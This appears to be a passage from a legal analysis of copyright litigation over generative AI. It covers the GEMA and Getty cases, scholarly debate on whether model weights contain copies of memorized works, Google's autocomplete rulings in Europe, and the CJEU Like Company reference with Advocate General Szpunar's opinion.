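OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (case 6 U 3662/25 e). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the judgment as under appeal on 19 August 2026. OpenAI had estimated that it would take about 18 months to get a hearing, which points to the spring of 2027. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the prohibitions on copies in the models and in the outputs if it posts €200,000 in security for each. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on the day of the Suno ruling that it was not final.

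The appeal judges could also ask the Court of Justice to interpret the directives. GEMA asked the trial judges to do so, but they declined, saying they had no doubts about EU law. Yet when OpenAI pleaded that it had made an excusable legal mistake, the same judges conceded that no supreme court had settled the scope of the reproduction right or of the text and data mining exception, and that no view clearly prevailed among scholars. That concession is a good reason for the appeal court to make the reference, unless the Court of Justice first answers the questions in a pending Hungarian case against Google.

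## Getty Images against Stability AI and whether a model contains copies

On 11 November 2025, a Munich court rejected the storage claim, that a model holds no copy of the works it trained on. The claim had succeeded a week earlier in London, where Stability AI defeated most of a lawsuit over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses, brought the suit. Unlike GEMA, Getty did not argue that the model stored its works, so the judge did not have to resolve that point.

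If a model's weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, the developer may infringe by making, keeping or distributing the model, even if nobody ever prompts it to reproduce the work.

### The claims Getty dropped

Getty originally alleged that Stability had scraped millions of images from its websites and trained several versions of Stable Diffusion on them without consent, according to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). It also sued over images that the program generated and for infringement of its database rights and trade marks.

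Getty abandoned much of this in June 2025, shortly before closing submissions at trial. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It dropped the copyright claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The database claim depended on the other two, so Getty dropped it as well.

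In December 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith formally dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. She wanted the order to record that Getty had pursued them to the end of the trial and then dropped them, so that nobody could later suggest, in Britain or elsewhere, that she had ruled on them (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The London case is therefore no authority on whether training on photographs infringes copyright, or on whether a generated image does. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where those questions remain open.

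### A claim about imports

The main copyright claim left was for *secondary infringement*, which in Britain means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing or selling them, while knowing or having reason to believe that they infringe. This is different from the American secondary liability in *Cox v. Sony*. The typical offender is a bookseller who imports pirated novels printed abroad. Section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers that bookseller by treating an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed.

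Getty applied the same provision to software. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's theory that Stability had imported and distributed a model whose making would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had happened in Britain. Training required copies of Getty's photographs, so on this theory the model was an infringing copy whatever its weights contained.

The theory let Getty avoid an argument about storage that it might well have lost. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, like part of Suno's generator. It turns random noise into a picture, guided by the prompt, without accessing its training images. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the experts on both sides agreed that the weights do not store the photographs directly or as pixel values, as comparing the size of the weights with that of the training data shows.

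Emad Mostaque's boast about compression gives a rough idea of the difference. If Stability compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes, the file has one or two bytes per image, about enough to record the brightness of one or two pixels.

The size of the file, however, rules out storing most of the training images but not storing a few. Mostaque's hundred terabytes work out at about 50 kilobytes per image, so a four-gigabyte file would have room for 80,000 of them, or 0.004 per cent of the total. Researchers have in fact extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. The judgment includes the observation, which Lemley and Cooper quote, that a single training image "has only a limited impact" on the weights. This is fair for a photograph that appears once in the data, but much less reliable for an image that appears hundreds of times.

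According to Taylor Wessing, Getty could have argued that the model's weights "effectively" store its photographs, either as patterns and statistics or as instructions for rendering them. To win that argument, Getty would probably have had to recover particular photographs from the model, but it had just abandoned the claim that depended on outputs.

### An infringing copy has to be a copy

Justice Smith accepted part of Getty's theory, holding that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloadable model is not exempt merely because it has no physical form. But she decided that an infringing copy must also be a copy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* connects this requirement to section 17 of the Act, which covers infringement by copying.

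She acknowledged that exposure to Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but found that by the end of training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). Stability had copied the photographs while making the model, but even if that copying infringed copyright, it did not make the model itself an infringing copy.

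Getty's reading sensibly aims to stop a company from doing abroad what would be unlawful in Britain, then selling the result to British customers. But the reading is hard to confine to AI. Under it, a manufacturer that designed an engine with the help of illegally photocopied manuals would be importing an infringing copy every time it sent a car with that engine to Britain. Justice Smith's reading limits the provision to things like pirated books, but it leaves foreign training outside British law.

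Her conclusion still depends on a fact about Stable Diffusion. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her description of it as a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". A claimant who could prove that a model did store a work would have a different case. Getty won the point about intangible articles, which may have made that case easier for someone else to bring.

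### Watermarks in the output

Getty puts a grey translucent banner with its name, or that of its subsidiary iStock, across the preview images on its websites. Stable Diffusion generated some pictures with versions of these watermarks. Getty argued that this misused its trade marks, which customers use to identify the business that supplies goods or services.

Getty won only in part. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Justice Smith's findings of infringement cover only the old 1.x and 2.x versions of the model. About thirty pages of the judgment concern how often the watermarks appear, a question the experts in the New York Times case also address. Stability later sought permission to appeal, arguing among other things that the vast majority of users who saw a watermark would discard the image and so would not see it as consumers do. The judge refused because no evidence supported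 this argument. By then, Stability had retired every version of the models in dispute.

Stability also blamed users in this part of the case, arguing that they were responsible for the watermarks. Mondaq's *First High Court judgement in the UK on copyright claims* reports that the judge rejected this argument because Stability was responsible for the training. A user who asks for a picture of a footballer has not asked for Getty's name across it, just as the user who wanted a song about Buddy Holly's death had not asked for "American Pie".

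The watermarks, like the four fictitious subscribers in Rural's telephone directory, are good evidence of where the material came from, because nobody would draw a Getty banner across a new picture without having seen one. But they are poor evidence that the picture underneath copies any particular photograph. The same banner appears on a vast number of training images, while each photograph may appear only once, so a model can learn the banner thoroughly and retain almost nothing of any single photograph.

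### The appeal

On 16 December 2025 Justice Smith allowed Getty to appeal against her ruling on secondary infringement. She considered the issue a point of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and let Getty argue all its grounds. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* identifies the central question as whether an article must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy.

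Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a developer that trains its model abroad and brings it to Britain could be liable even if the weights contain no copies. If Stability wins, British courts will still have to decide what happens when a claimant proves that a model memorized its work.

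### Why London and Munich can both be right

One court found copies in a model and the other did not, but they had different questions and very different evidence before them.

| | Getty v. Stability AI, London | GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Is an imported model an "infringing copy" because making it in Britain would have infringed? | Do the weights reproduce the works "in any form"? |
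| Claimant's position on storage | Did not claim that the model stores copies | Claimed that the models hold all nine lyrics |
| Evidence from output | Claim abandoned before closing submissions | Lyrics returned in reply to simple questions |
| Type of model | Image generator | Language model |

The type of model matters because the usual evidence of memorization is exact recovery, which is easier to show for a lyric than for a photograph. A shared run of words can be checked directly, but two pictures of the same footballer may look alike because they show the same person.

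A British judge might well have agreed with the Munich court if given GEMA's evidence. Under section 17, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means, and Justice Smith's reasoning does not require a stored work to keep its original format. On Getty's evidence, the Munich court would have had no recognisable photograph to compare with an output. The courts might still disagree in a borderline case, because the Munich court inferred storage from the output without knowing how the weights encode a lyric, and Justice Smith did not have to decide whether she would do the same.

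Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) treats the ruling that an article can be intangible as an apparent departure from EU copyright principles. On that point, British law now looks more favourable to copyright holders than EU law, even though Getty lost the case.

### What American law means by a copy

No American court has decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work that the model has memorized. Section 101 of the US copyright statute defines copies as "material objects" in which a work is fixed. A work is fixed when its embodiment is stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for a period of "more than transitory duration". The definition of copies also covers methods of fixation invented later, and works that people can perceive only with a machine.

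Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, section 101 rules out infringing copies. It counts an embodiment as fixed only if it exists "by or under the authority of the author", and an infringer acts without that authority. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges cannot settle the status of weights by plain meaning alone. Despite this careless phrase, however, courts can still apply the definition's requirement that a work be stable.

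Computer memory can hold a copy, even though the 1s and 0s of an electronic book look nothing like a printed page. The copy does not have to be perfect. Lemley and Cooper regard a JPEG, which discards some detail through *lossy compression*, as a partial copy, and the Munich judges took a similar view of an MP3 file. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann added that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others.

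As in Munich, the comparison leaves out chance. A model may not return a memorized passage on every attempt. Courts have occasionally considered works that vary, as in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), where a federal appeals court held that a wildflower garden was too changeable to be fixed. Lemley and Cooper think the decision went too far, since gardeners work from plans and get broadly predictable results. The case is also a weak precedent for developers, because a garden keeps growing, while a finished model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further.

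A video game case, *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), is a closer comparison. The Ninth Circuit considered files that created new levels for a game. The files contained none of the game's artwork but specified which of its images to display and where. The court held that Micro Star infringed by selling the files. The case helps copyright holders because it shows that a file may infringe by holding instructions for producing protected expression.

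Lemley and Cooper see two differences. First, a game can display only what its designers put into it, however the player combines the pieces. Second, the infringement in *Micro Star* lay in the gameplay on the screen, so the court did not need to find that the new levels were already in the game. They also consider *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets partly at random as players arrive. They expect that a court would regard each planet as created on arrival, not fixed in the game beforehand.

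Microsoft Word produces *Hamlet* only if a user types it in, whereas a user can open a copy saved on a disk with just the file's name. Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. Lemley and Cooper argue that a model's position depends on how much a user must supply to get a particular work out.

### Three classes of work

Lemley and Cooper apply this measure by sorting the works in a model's training data according to how easily people can recover them.

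| How people can recover the work | Example | Is there a copy in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, with a short prompt | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* or *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of tries | A work that deterministic decoding does not return | Probably not |
| Not at all with known methods | *Sandman Slim* in the same model | Apparently not |

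They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the books that can be reliably extracted from it, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for making one. They slightly overstate the evidence by putting the extraction probability above 95 per cent throughout these books. In Cooper's own measurements, passages that the model reproduces at least half the time cover only 43 per cent of *Harry Potter*. But the argument does not depend on the higher figure, because beam search still recovered almost the whole novel from a few words.

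The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only after many tries. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a decision tree that branches at every token. If the branch that matches a novel is a copy stored in the model, then every other branch ought to be stored there too, including texts that nobody has ever written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁵ possible passages of 17 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. It would be strange to describe all of those passages as fixed in a file that fits on one computer. Lemley and Cooper therefore say that the model holds ingredients, and that the copy is made when somebody succeeds in producing it.

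They admit that the picture is incomplete. The novel's branch may have a probability of one in a thousand when every other branch has one in a hundred million. In that case, training on the novel has made its branch 100,000 times as likely as any other. Treating all the branches alike ignores that difference, which is what memorization means.

Lemley and Cooper's line is also unstable because it depends on the decoding method as well as the weights. A passage that random sampling produces once in a thousand tries may still be the most likely continuation, and beam search will then return it every time. The same file could therefore fall on either side of the line depending on which program someone uses to read it. As extraction methods improved, more works would count as copied, and a developer could learn from a new research paper that a model it released years ago had always been an infringing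 copy. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as research advances.

### The case for looking only at the output

Several scholars, including Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), would avoid these difficulties by leaving the weights out of copyright altogether. Lemley and Cooper, who disagree, report that Haviv and colleagues draw a comparison with brain scans. A scan may carry information about a picture someone has seen, but a separate program must reconstruct a recognisable image from the signals. Haviv and colleagues think that extraction likewise depends too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the work is in the model.

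In *The Fallacy of the File* (2025), Aline Larroyed criticizes the metaphor of a model as a filing cabinet because it leads courts to look for files in the model, although nobody can point to a novel in the weights. Matthew Sag, in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, accepts that some memorization matters to copyright but rejects the comparison with compressed files, because most people who hear "compression" think of MP3s. He also sees "no hard-edged distinction between memorization and learning", so he considers eliminating memorization neither realistic nor desirable.

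This side's best argument builds on Sag's point. Training adjusts the same weights in the same way whether the model is learning grammar, a proverb or the first page of a novel. If the law forbids a sufficiently strong imprint, a developer has no clear way to know in advance when learning becomes unlawful copying. Under a rule that covered only outputs, authors would still have some protection, because they could sue whenever a passage from their work reached a user. People don't read weights, and a copy that no reader sees does not replace the sale of a book.

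The brain-scan comparison is less convincing. In a scan, a second system produces the picture, but in extraction the model being examined produces the text itself. The prompt cannot be the source when six tokens yield a novel, and researchers use controls to detect cases where the prompt is the source. Haviv and colleagues also describe memorized material as mostly generic or weakly protected, which the results for novels contradict.

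Lemley and Cooper sympathize with an output rule as policy but doubt that it is American law. Courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to somebody. For example, copyright protected J. D. Salinger's private letters even though he had never published them. The best support for such a requirement is the Ninth Circuit's remark in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital* (2013) that storing material nobody can access is unlikely to infringe. But few memorized works are that inaccessible, at least in a model whose weights anyone can download.

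### The case that memorization is enough

Cooper and Grimmelmann take the opposite position in *The Files are in the Computer*, arguing that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it for copyright purposes, and that producing the text is only evidence of the memorization. The US Copyright Office reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 report on generative AI training, reasoning that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is too.

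This position fits the words of section 101 well. Weights can sit unchanged on a disk for years, plainly more than a transitory duration, and the statute covers works that people can perceive only with a machine. The randomness comes later, during decoding. A scratched DVD that plays correctly once in a thousand attempts still has the film on it. Lemley and Cooper could answer that the disc, unlike a model, does not produce 999 other films on the remaining attempts, but a model's ability to produce other outputs does not determine whether it contains the work.

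The Copyright Office's version is incomplete because the stability of the weights does not show that they contain any given work, which has to be proved separately. Lemley and Cooper also criticize the Office for citing no case in support. Cooper and Grimmelmann address the missing proof by requiring a probability high enough to rule out coincidence.

Cooper is an author on both sides of this disagreement. Cooper and Lemley accept the earlier test as proof of memorization, but they argue that memorized text is a legal copy only if people can recover it with relatively little effort. The earlier position seems to fit the wording of the statute better. Judges may still prefer the later one, because it spares them from declaring a model unlawful over text that hardly anyone could get out of it.

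The article discloses that Lemley has worked for AI developers. He represented defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Andersen*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The article's finding that some models probably do contain copies is more credible because it is unwelcome to developers. Its treatment of works that take many tries to extract helps developers, so readers have more reason to examine it closely.

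### What follows if a model contains a copy

A developer whose model contains a copy has infringed unless some defence applies, even if the text never appears in an output. A few memorized pages would be sufficient if they contained enough protected expression. Each new copy of the model would also be a new copy of the works inside it.

Treating a model as containing copies falls hardest on developers of open-weight models. OpenAI keeps its weights on its own computers, while Meta let the public download Llama. Lemley and Cooper think a strict application of the law punishes this openness, though they see no good policy reason to do so. Courts award statutory damages per work, not per copy, so the extra exposure may come less from those damages than from the people who download the model, since every business that put Llama on its own servers would be making its own copy of *Harry Potter*.

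American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times asked for this in its complaint. Removing a single work from a model instead is very difficult and may damage the model in other ways. Developers cannot easily buy licences for only the memorized works, because they do not know which works those are. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1 per cent of the books in Books3. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take more than a thousand years, and Books3 is a small part of what Llama trained on.

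Even if a court found that the weights contain a copy, the developer would not necessarily be liable. Courts excuse *de minimis* copying, meaning copying too trivial to matter, and sometimes consider how observable the copied work is. They have excused films that briefly showed a whole artwork in the background. Lemley and Cooper would extend the idea to text that users cannot practically extract from a product, though no court has done so and the argument usually fails in other settings. Developers may also argue that they never chose to keep any particular novel in the weights, which would bring the volition rule into the dispute over storage.

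Fair use is probably the better defence. If training on a book is lawful because the model uses it to produce new text, the traces left by training may be lawful for the same reason, provided they stay in the model. The defence weakens as the model outputs more of the book's text. It is also harder to make for a model than for a training set, because the developer sells the model, or access to it, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

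Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law that ignored copies nobody perceives. Congress could achieve this by deleting the word "reproduced" from the definition of fixation, so that a work would count as fixed only if it could be perceived or communicated. They do not recommend asking for the change, because they fear that lobbyists would get a chance to rewrite the statute and make it worse.

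## Google in the European courts and text produced by an automatic process

Google defended autocomplete in European courts a decade before anyone sued over a chatbot's answers. As a user types into the search box, autocomplete suggests ways to finish the query, based largely on what other people have searched for. Record companies, an insurer and a German businessman sued over these suggestions. Google argued that nobody at the company had chosen the words, because an algorithm had produced them from users' searches. French and German judges gave this argument very different weight.

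### Search suggestions in France and Germany

SNEP, which represents the large record companies in France, complained that typing the name of an artist or album into Google brought up suggestions such as "Torrent", "Megaupload" and "Rapidshare", all associated with file sharing. It relied on article L. 336-2 of the French intellectual property code, which lets a court order measures against anyone able to help prevent or stop an infringement of copyright or related rights. SNEP did not claim that the suggestions copied anything.

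In 2011 the Paris appeal court refused to order Google to remove the suggestions. It reasoned that a suggestion is not itself an infringement, that users decide whether to download, and that the sites would still exist if Google stopped suggesting them. On 12 July 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision. It held that Google's service systematically steered users towards sites with unauthorised recordings and so offered them the means to infringe. It said that removing the suggestions would make the sites harder to find, and that the measure did not have to be completely effective.

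The fact that the process was automatic did not help Google, because the provision applies whether or not the defendant infringed or meant to. If somebody was infringing, a French court could in principle use the provision to make an AI developer filter song lyrics out of a chatbot's answers, without deciding whether the model holds a copy.

Eleven months later the same court accepted the argument it had disregarded in SNEP's case. When users typed "Lyonnaise de g", Google suggested "Lyonnaise de garantie escroc" (*escroc* means "crook"). The insurer Lyonnaise de garantie sued for public insult under the French press law of 1881 and won on appeal in Paris. On 19 June 2013 the Cour de cassation reversed the judgment. It reasoned that because the feature worked purely automatically and produced random results, Google could not have intended to make the remark or to give the words any meaning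 beyond their juxtaposition.

"Random" is a poor description of a program that ranks suggestions by popularity, and in SNEP's case the court had called the same feature's effect systematic. The outcomes are still compatible, because an insult is something a person expresses, so having no will to express it is a natural defence, while civil liability for copying in France does not depend on the copier's good faith.

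The German Federal Court of Justice had decided a similar dispute five weeks earlier, on 14 May 2013 (case VI ZR 269/12). The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online and its founder, whose name Google completed with "Scientology" and *Betrug*, the German word for fraud. The courts in Cologne had dismissed the claim. The federal judges held that users would take the suggestions to mean there was a factual connection between the founder and the words, and that the suggestions violated his right of personality if there was none.

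The judges also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because its program had evaluated users' behaviour and presented the results as suggestions. But Google was not liable merely for developing and using the software. It had no general duty to check suggestions in advance, and became liable only if it failed to act after learning of a particular unlawful one.

Two of these three cases concern reputation, and the copyright case is about an order to help stop other people's infringements. None decides whether a program that outputs a protected text word by word has copied it. The German rule is especially easy to misapply, because its notice requirement comes from personality rights law and would not normally protect someone who directly infringes copyright.

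### Where EU copyright law takes account of automation

The Court of Justice of the EU had already considered an automatic copying process in *Infopaq*, which the Munich judges cited. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, used software that scanned newspapers, searched them for keywords and printed each keyword with the five words on either side, making an eleven-word extract. These extracts could be reproductions even though a program had selected them. Automation mattered only to an exception for temporary copies, which covers transient copies that are an essential part of a technological process and have no economic significance of their own. The exception did not cover the printouts because they were not transient.

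In a 2010 case about advertising keywords, again involving Google, the Court said that a company storing other people's material can be exempt from liability if its role is merely technical, automatic and passive. The exemption suits a web host better than a chatbot, which generates the answer it delivers.

### The publisher and the dolphins

The Court's first case on generative AI arose from an article published by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. Its website, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó still wanted to put dolphins in an aquarium by the lake. The article had 579 words and contained details that few others had reported, according to *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis that Google funded.

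Somebody then asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a Hungarian summary of the site's article about Kozsó's plan. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The answer added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The stated volume also does not match the dimensions, since a pool 5 metres deep throughout would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

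Like Company sued Google Ireland over this answer and over what it said was continuous use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Its claim relies on the *press publishers' right*, not on copyright in the articles. The EU created this right in Article 15 of its 2019 copyright directive. It gives publishers control over how internet services use their publications online, but it does not cover individual words or "very short extracts".

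The answer is limited evidence that Gemini had processed the article, because the request supplied the singer, the dolphins, the lake and the website. A model could have produced a passable answer from those details alone and made up the rest. Google says most of the answer was a hallucination. Only details in the answer that match the article and were missing from the request would show that Gemini had processed it.

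Bonadio and colleagues point out that the training data for the relevant model ended in February 2023, five months before the article appeared. The model therefore could not have learned the article in training, but this also weakens the generation claim for any detail that matches the article. If the model could not have learned the detail from its training data, the most likely source is the article itself, fetched from the web at the time of the request. Google's chatbot can do this through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt before the model starts predicting.

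### Four questions from Hungary

The Hungarian court suspended the case and put four questions to the Court of Justice. Their wording appears in the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), published by the Court under its usual English abbreviation:

1. Does a chatbot communicate text to the public by displaying text "partially identical to the content of web pages of press publishers", if the passage is long enough for Article 15 to protect it? If so, does it have "any relevance" that the chatbot "merely predicts the next word on the basis of observed patterns"?
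2. Is training "an instance of reproduction" where the model "is built on the basis of the observation and matching of patterns"?
3. If it is, does the exception for text and data mining cover "such reproduction of lawfully accessible works"?
4. If a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays some or all of it, is this "reproduction on the part of the chatbot service provider"?

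The second half of question 1 is the generation claim almost word for word, and question 4 contains the claim about the user. The storage claim appears only indirectly, in question 2's description of training.

The Hungarian court also adopted much of the defendant's vocabulary, including the word "merely". It described Gemini as neither a database nor an information retrieval system, yet added that Gemini collects data through Google Search. It called the training "string searching", which means finding an exact sequence of characters in a text and has little to do with learning patterns. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) quotes Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser on the case, as writing that the Hungarian court was "evidently lost in the AI landscape".

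### What the parties told the Court

Fifteen judges heard the case in Luxembourg on 10 March 2026. Google's lawyer Zoltán Szür told them that training teaches the model patterns of language, from which it can "construct new text by predicting the next word", according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. His colleague Albrecht Conrad added that a process based on probabilities may produce a text that already exists: "Statistically, it's something you cannot exclude."

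That is true of a short phrase, but given the experiments on unseen novels, training or retrieval explains a long match far better than chance does. Octavia Spineanu-Matei, the judge responsible for preparing the case, asked whether Google acknowledged the risk that a model memorizes text. Conrad conceded that nobody could completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced a particular article. The lack of evidence is a better defence than the account of how the model predicts text, because a human defendant could rely on it equally well.

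One of Google's fallback arguments was that the answers reached no *new public*, because anyone with an internet connection could already read the articles. EU law often requires a new public before it treats a further online use as a communication to the public. The Court had rejected similar reasoning in 2018, in a case about a school website that reposted a photograph from a travel site. Google's other fallback arguments were that the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining applied, and that Hungarian law did not apply to training that had taken place elsewhere. *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether training abroad escapes EU copyright rules.

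Like Company replied that the answer showed the chatbot "knew" the article. It said it had agreed to appear in search results, but not to have its content retold in a chat window. It also warned that if the place of training mattered, a developer could avoid European law by moving its servers.

The European Commission urged the judges to assess training and output separately. It argued that detecting patterns in a large collection of texts is not in itself reproduction, though this depends on how a system works in practice. It also considered the whole reference inadmissible. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) considered the publisher's complaint plausible but the reference problematic, and asked the Court to be cautious.

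### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, in 240 numbered points. An Advocate General's opinion proposes a solution to the Court, which often follows it but does not have to. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, had objected to Szpunar's questions at the hearing, fearing that he would conflate training and output, but Szpunar treated them separately in the opinion.

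On output, he rejected the generation claim as a general defence. The Kluwer Copyright Blog reports his view that a predictive process does not in itself take an answer outside the press publishers' right. The answer's status depends on the text that reaches the reader and how the chatbot obtained the article.

According to the CJEU's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot's use of an article may infringe the reproduction right in two ways. One is through unlawful access, for example by getting around a paywall. The other is through the chatbot's answer, which may relate the article's facts but infringes if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that the reader no longer needs the original. If the chatbot systematically gives such answers to users' questions, the provider also infringes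 the right to make the publication available to the public.

Rijo adds that a paraphrase can fail this test, and that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. But Like Company's own example probably passes the test, which helps Google. The site has no paywall, and the chatbot's answer invents a swimming pool, so it reuses little, if any, of the article's form of expression.

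The weak point of Szpunar's test is its threshold. Article 15 leaves publishers without protection only for individual words and very short extracts. An answer that copied three paragraphs of a long article would exceed that limit, but it might still be lawful under Szpunar's test because it would not make the rest of the article unnecessary. He reasons that the right protects a publisher's investment and not the news itself, but this does not obviously justify allowing longer extracts than the directive does.

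Publishers have the opposite complaint, that the test misses most of the harm. A reader can learn what Kozsó is planning from three sentences of plain fact, and then has no reason to visit the site or see its advertisements. Anyone may write those sentences. Verfassungsblog (2025) argued before the hearing that the legally correct answers would expose a policy gap, because the EU has no coherent way to pay rights holders for such uses. Bonadio and colleagues, who mostly side with Google on the law, also support paying them.

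Szpunar did not accept that a user who asks for a copy is always the one who makes it. He would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively. The second condition closely resembles the one the Court applied in 2021 to YouTube and its users' uploads. It is stricter on Google than the German judges were over search suggestions, where they required Google to act only after a complaint.

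Article 15 does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individual users, so if the person who typed the request made the reproduction, usually nobody would have infringed the press publishers' right. Bonadio and colleagues consider users responsible for the outputs they request. On that view, the right would offer very little protection against chatbots that produce text only on request, as nearly all do.

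Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the question about training, because he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. He gave a view anyway for completeness, but warned that parts of it were provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He thinks that training involves reproduction, which Bonadio and colleagues deny, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. A developer that trained in the EU on Books3, the pirated collection in Llama's training data, would therefore have difficulty relying on the exception.

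The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) refers to the part on chatbot answers. The part on training may matter more to Google's wider business, and there the company got most of what it wanted.

### What the possible answers would mean

The judges began their deliberations after the opinion and have not yet given judgment. Their answers will bind the Hungarian court and any other national court that faces the same questions, but those courts will still have to find the facts.

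| Issue | If the Court holds that | National courts would |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | it takes an answer outside the right | establish how the text came about, and dismiss the claim even over a long match |
| Next-word prediction | it is irrelevant | compare the answer with the article as they would compare two human texts |
| Who makes the copy | the user does | dismiss most claims against chatbot providers under Article 15 |
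| Who makes the copy | the provider does, on Szpunar's conditions | examine the provider's business model and safeguards |
| Training | the questions are hypothetical | decide for themselves or make a new reference |
| Training | it is not reproduction | reject claims over training itself without reaching the exception |
| Training | it is reproduction that the exception covers | examine lawful access and whether the rights holder opted out |
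| Training | it is reproduction that the exception does not cover | find infringement where a developer trained in the EU without a licence |

A ruling that an answer falls outside the right because it is predicted would be very hard to apply. Every answer from a language model is a prediction, even one that repeats a fetched article from beginning to end, so the rule would exempt the whole technology. To avoid this, a court would have to distinguish mere prediction from reproduction by prediction, which it could do only by comparing the texts. The phrase in question 1 is better read as describing how a copy might come about, not whether one exists.

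The Court could also limit its ruling to the press publishers' right, as the European Copyright Society recommends. The ruling's effect on authors' copyright would then depend on which part a later court used. Article 15 takes its rights of reproduction and making available from the 2001 copyright directive, which also protects authors, so a holding that text produced by prediction can still be a reproduction should apply to authors' works too. Szpunar's condition that the reader no longer needs the original should not carry over, because it follows from the purpose of protecting publishers' investment, whereas an author's right can cover a single creative sentence. Under that condition, OpenAI might have escaped liability for the 15 words of "Männer" in the Munich case over song lyrics, since they do not replace the song.

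On training, the Munich judges held that the exception does not cover works that remain in the finished model. If the Court declines to answer questions 2 and 3, the judges hearing OpenAI's appeal could refer the point to it. Hungarian courts have since referred two more cases on generative AI, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, so the Court may not need a referral from Munich.

If the Court instead adopts Szpunar's provisional view, many European disputes over training will turn on opt-outs. National courts have already made opt-outs harder for publishers to prove. Clifford Chance describes appeal rulings in Hamburg and Denmark that a reservation written in ordinary language on a website was ineffective because a scraping program could not read or act on it. The Hamburg judges based this on the technology of 2021, and the argument would be harder to make today for a developer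 whose own model can read and summarise a page of legal terms.

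## Thomson Reuters against Ross and liability for training when no output infringes

The autocomplete argument is about what a model does once it is built. To build one, a developer copies works into a data set, and that copying can infringe even if the model never outputs a protected sentence. In Europe, whether the copying is legal depends largely on the text and data mining exception. In the United States it depends on fair use, and the first appeals court to rule on the question decided against a company whose product never showed users any of the text the company had copied.

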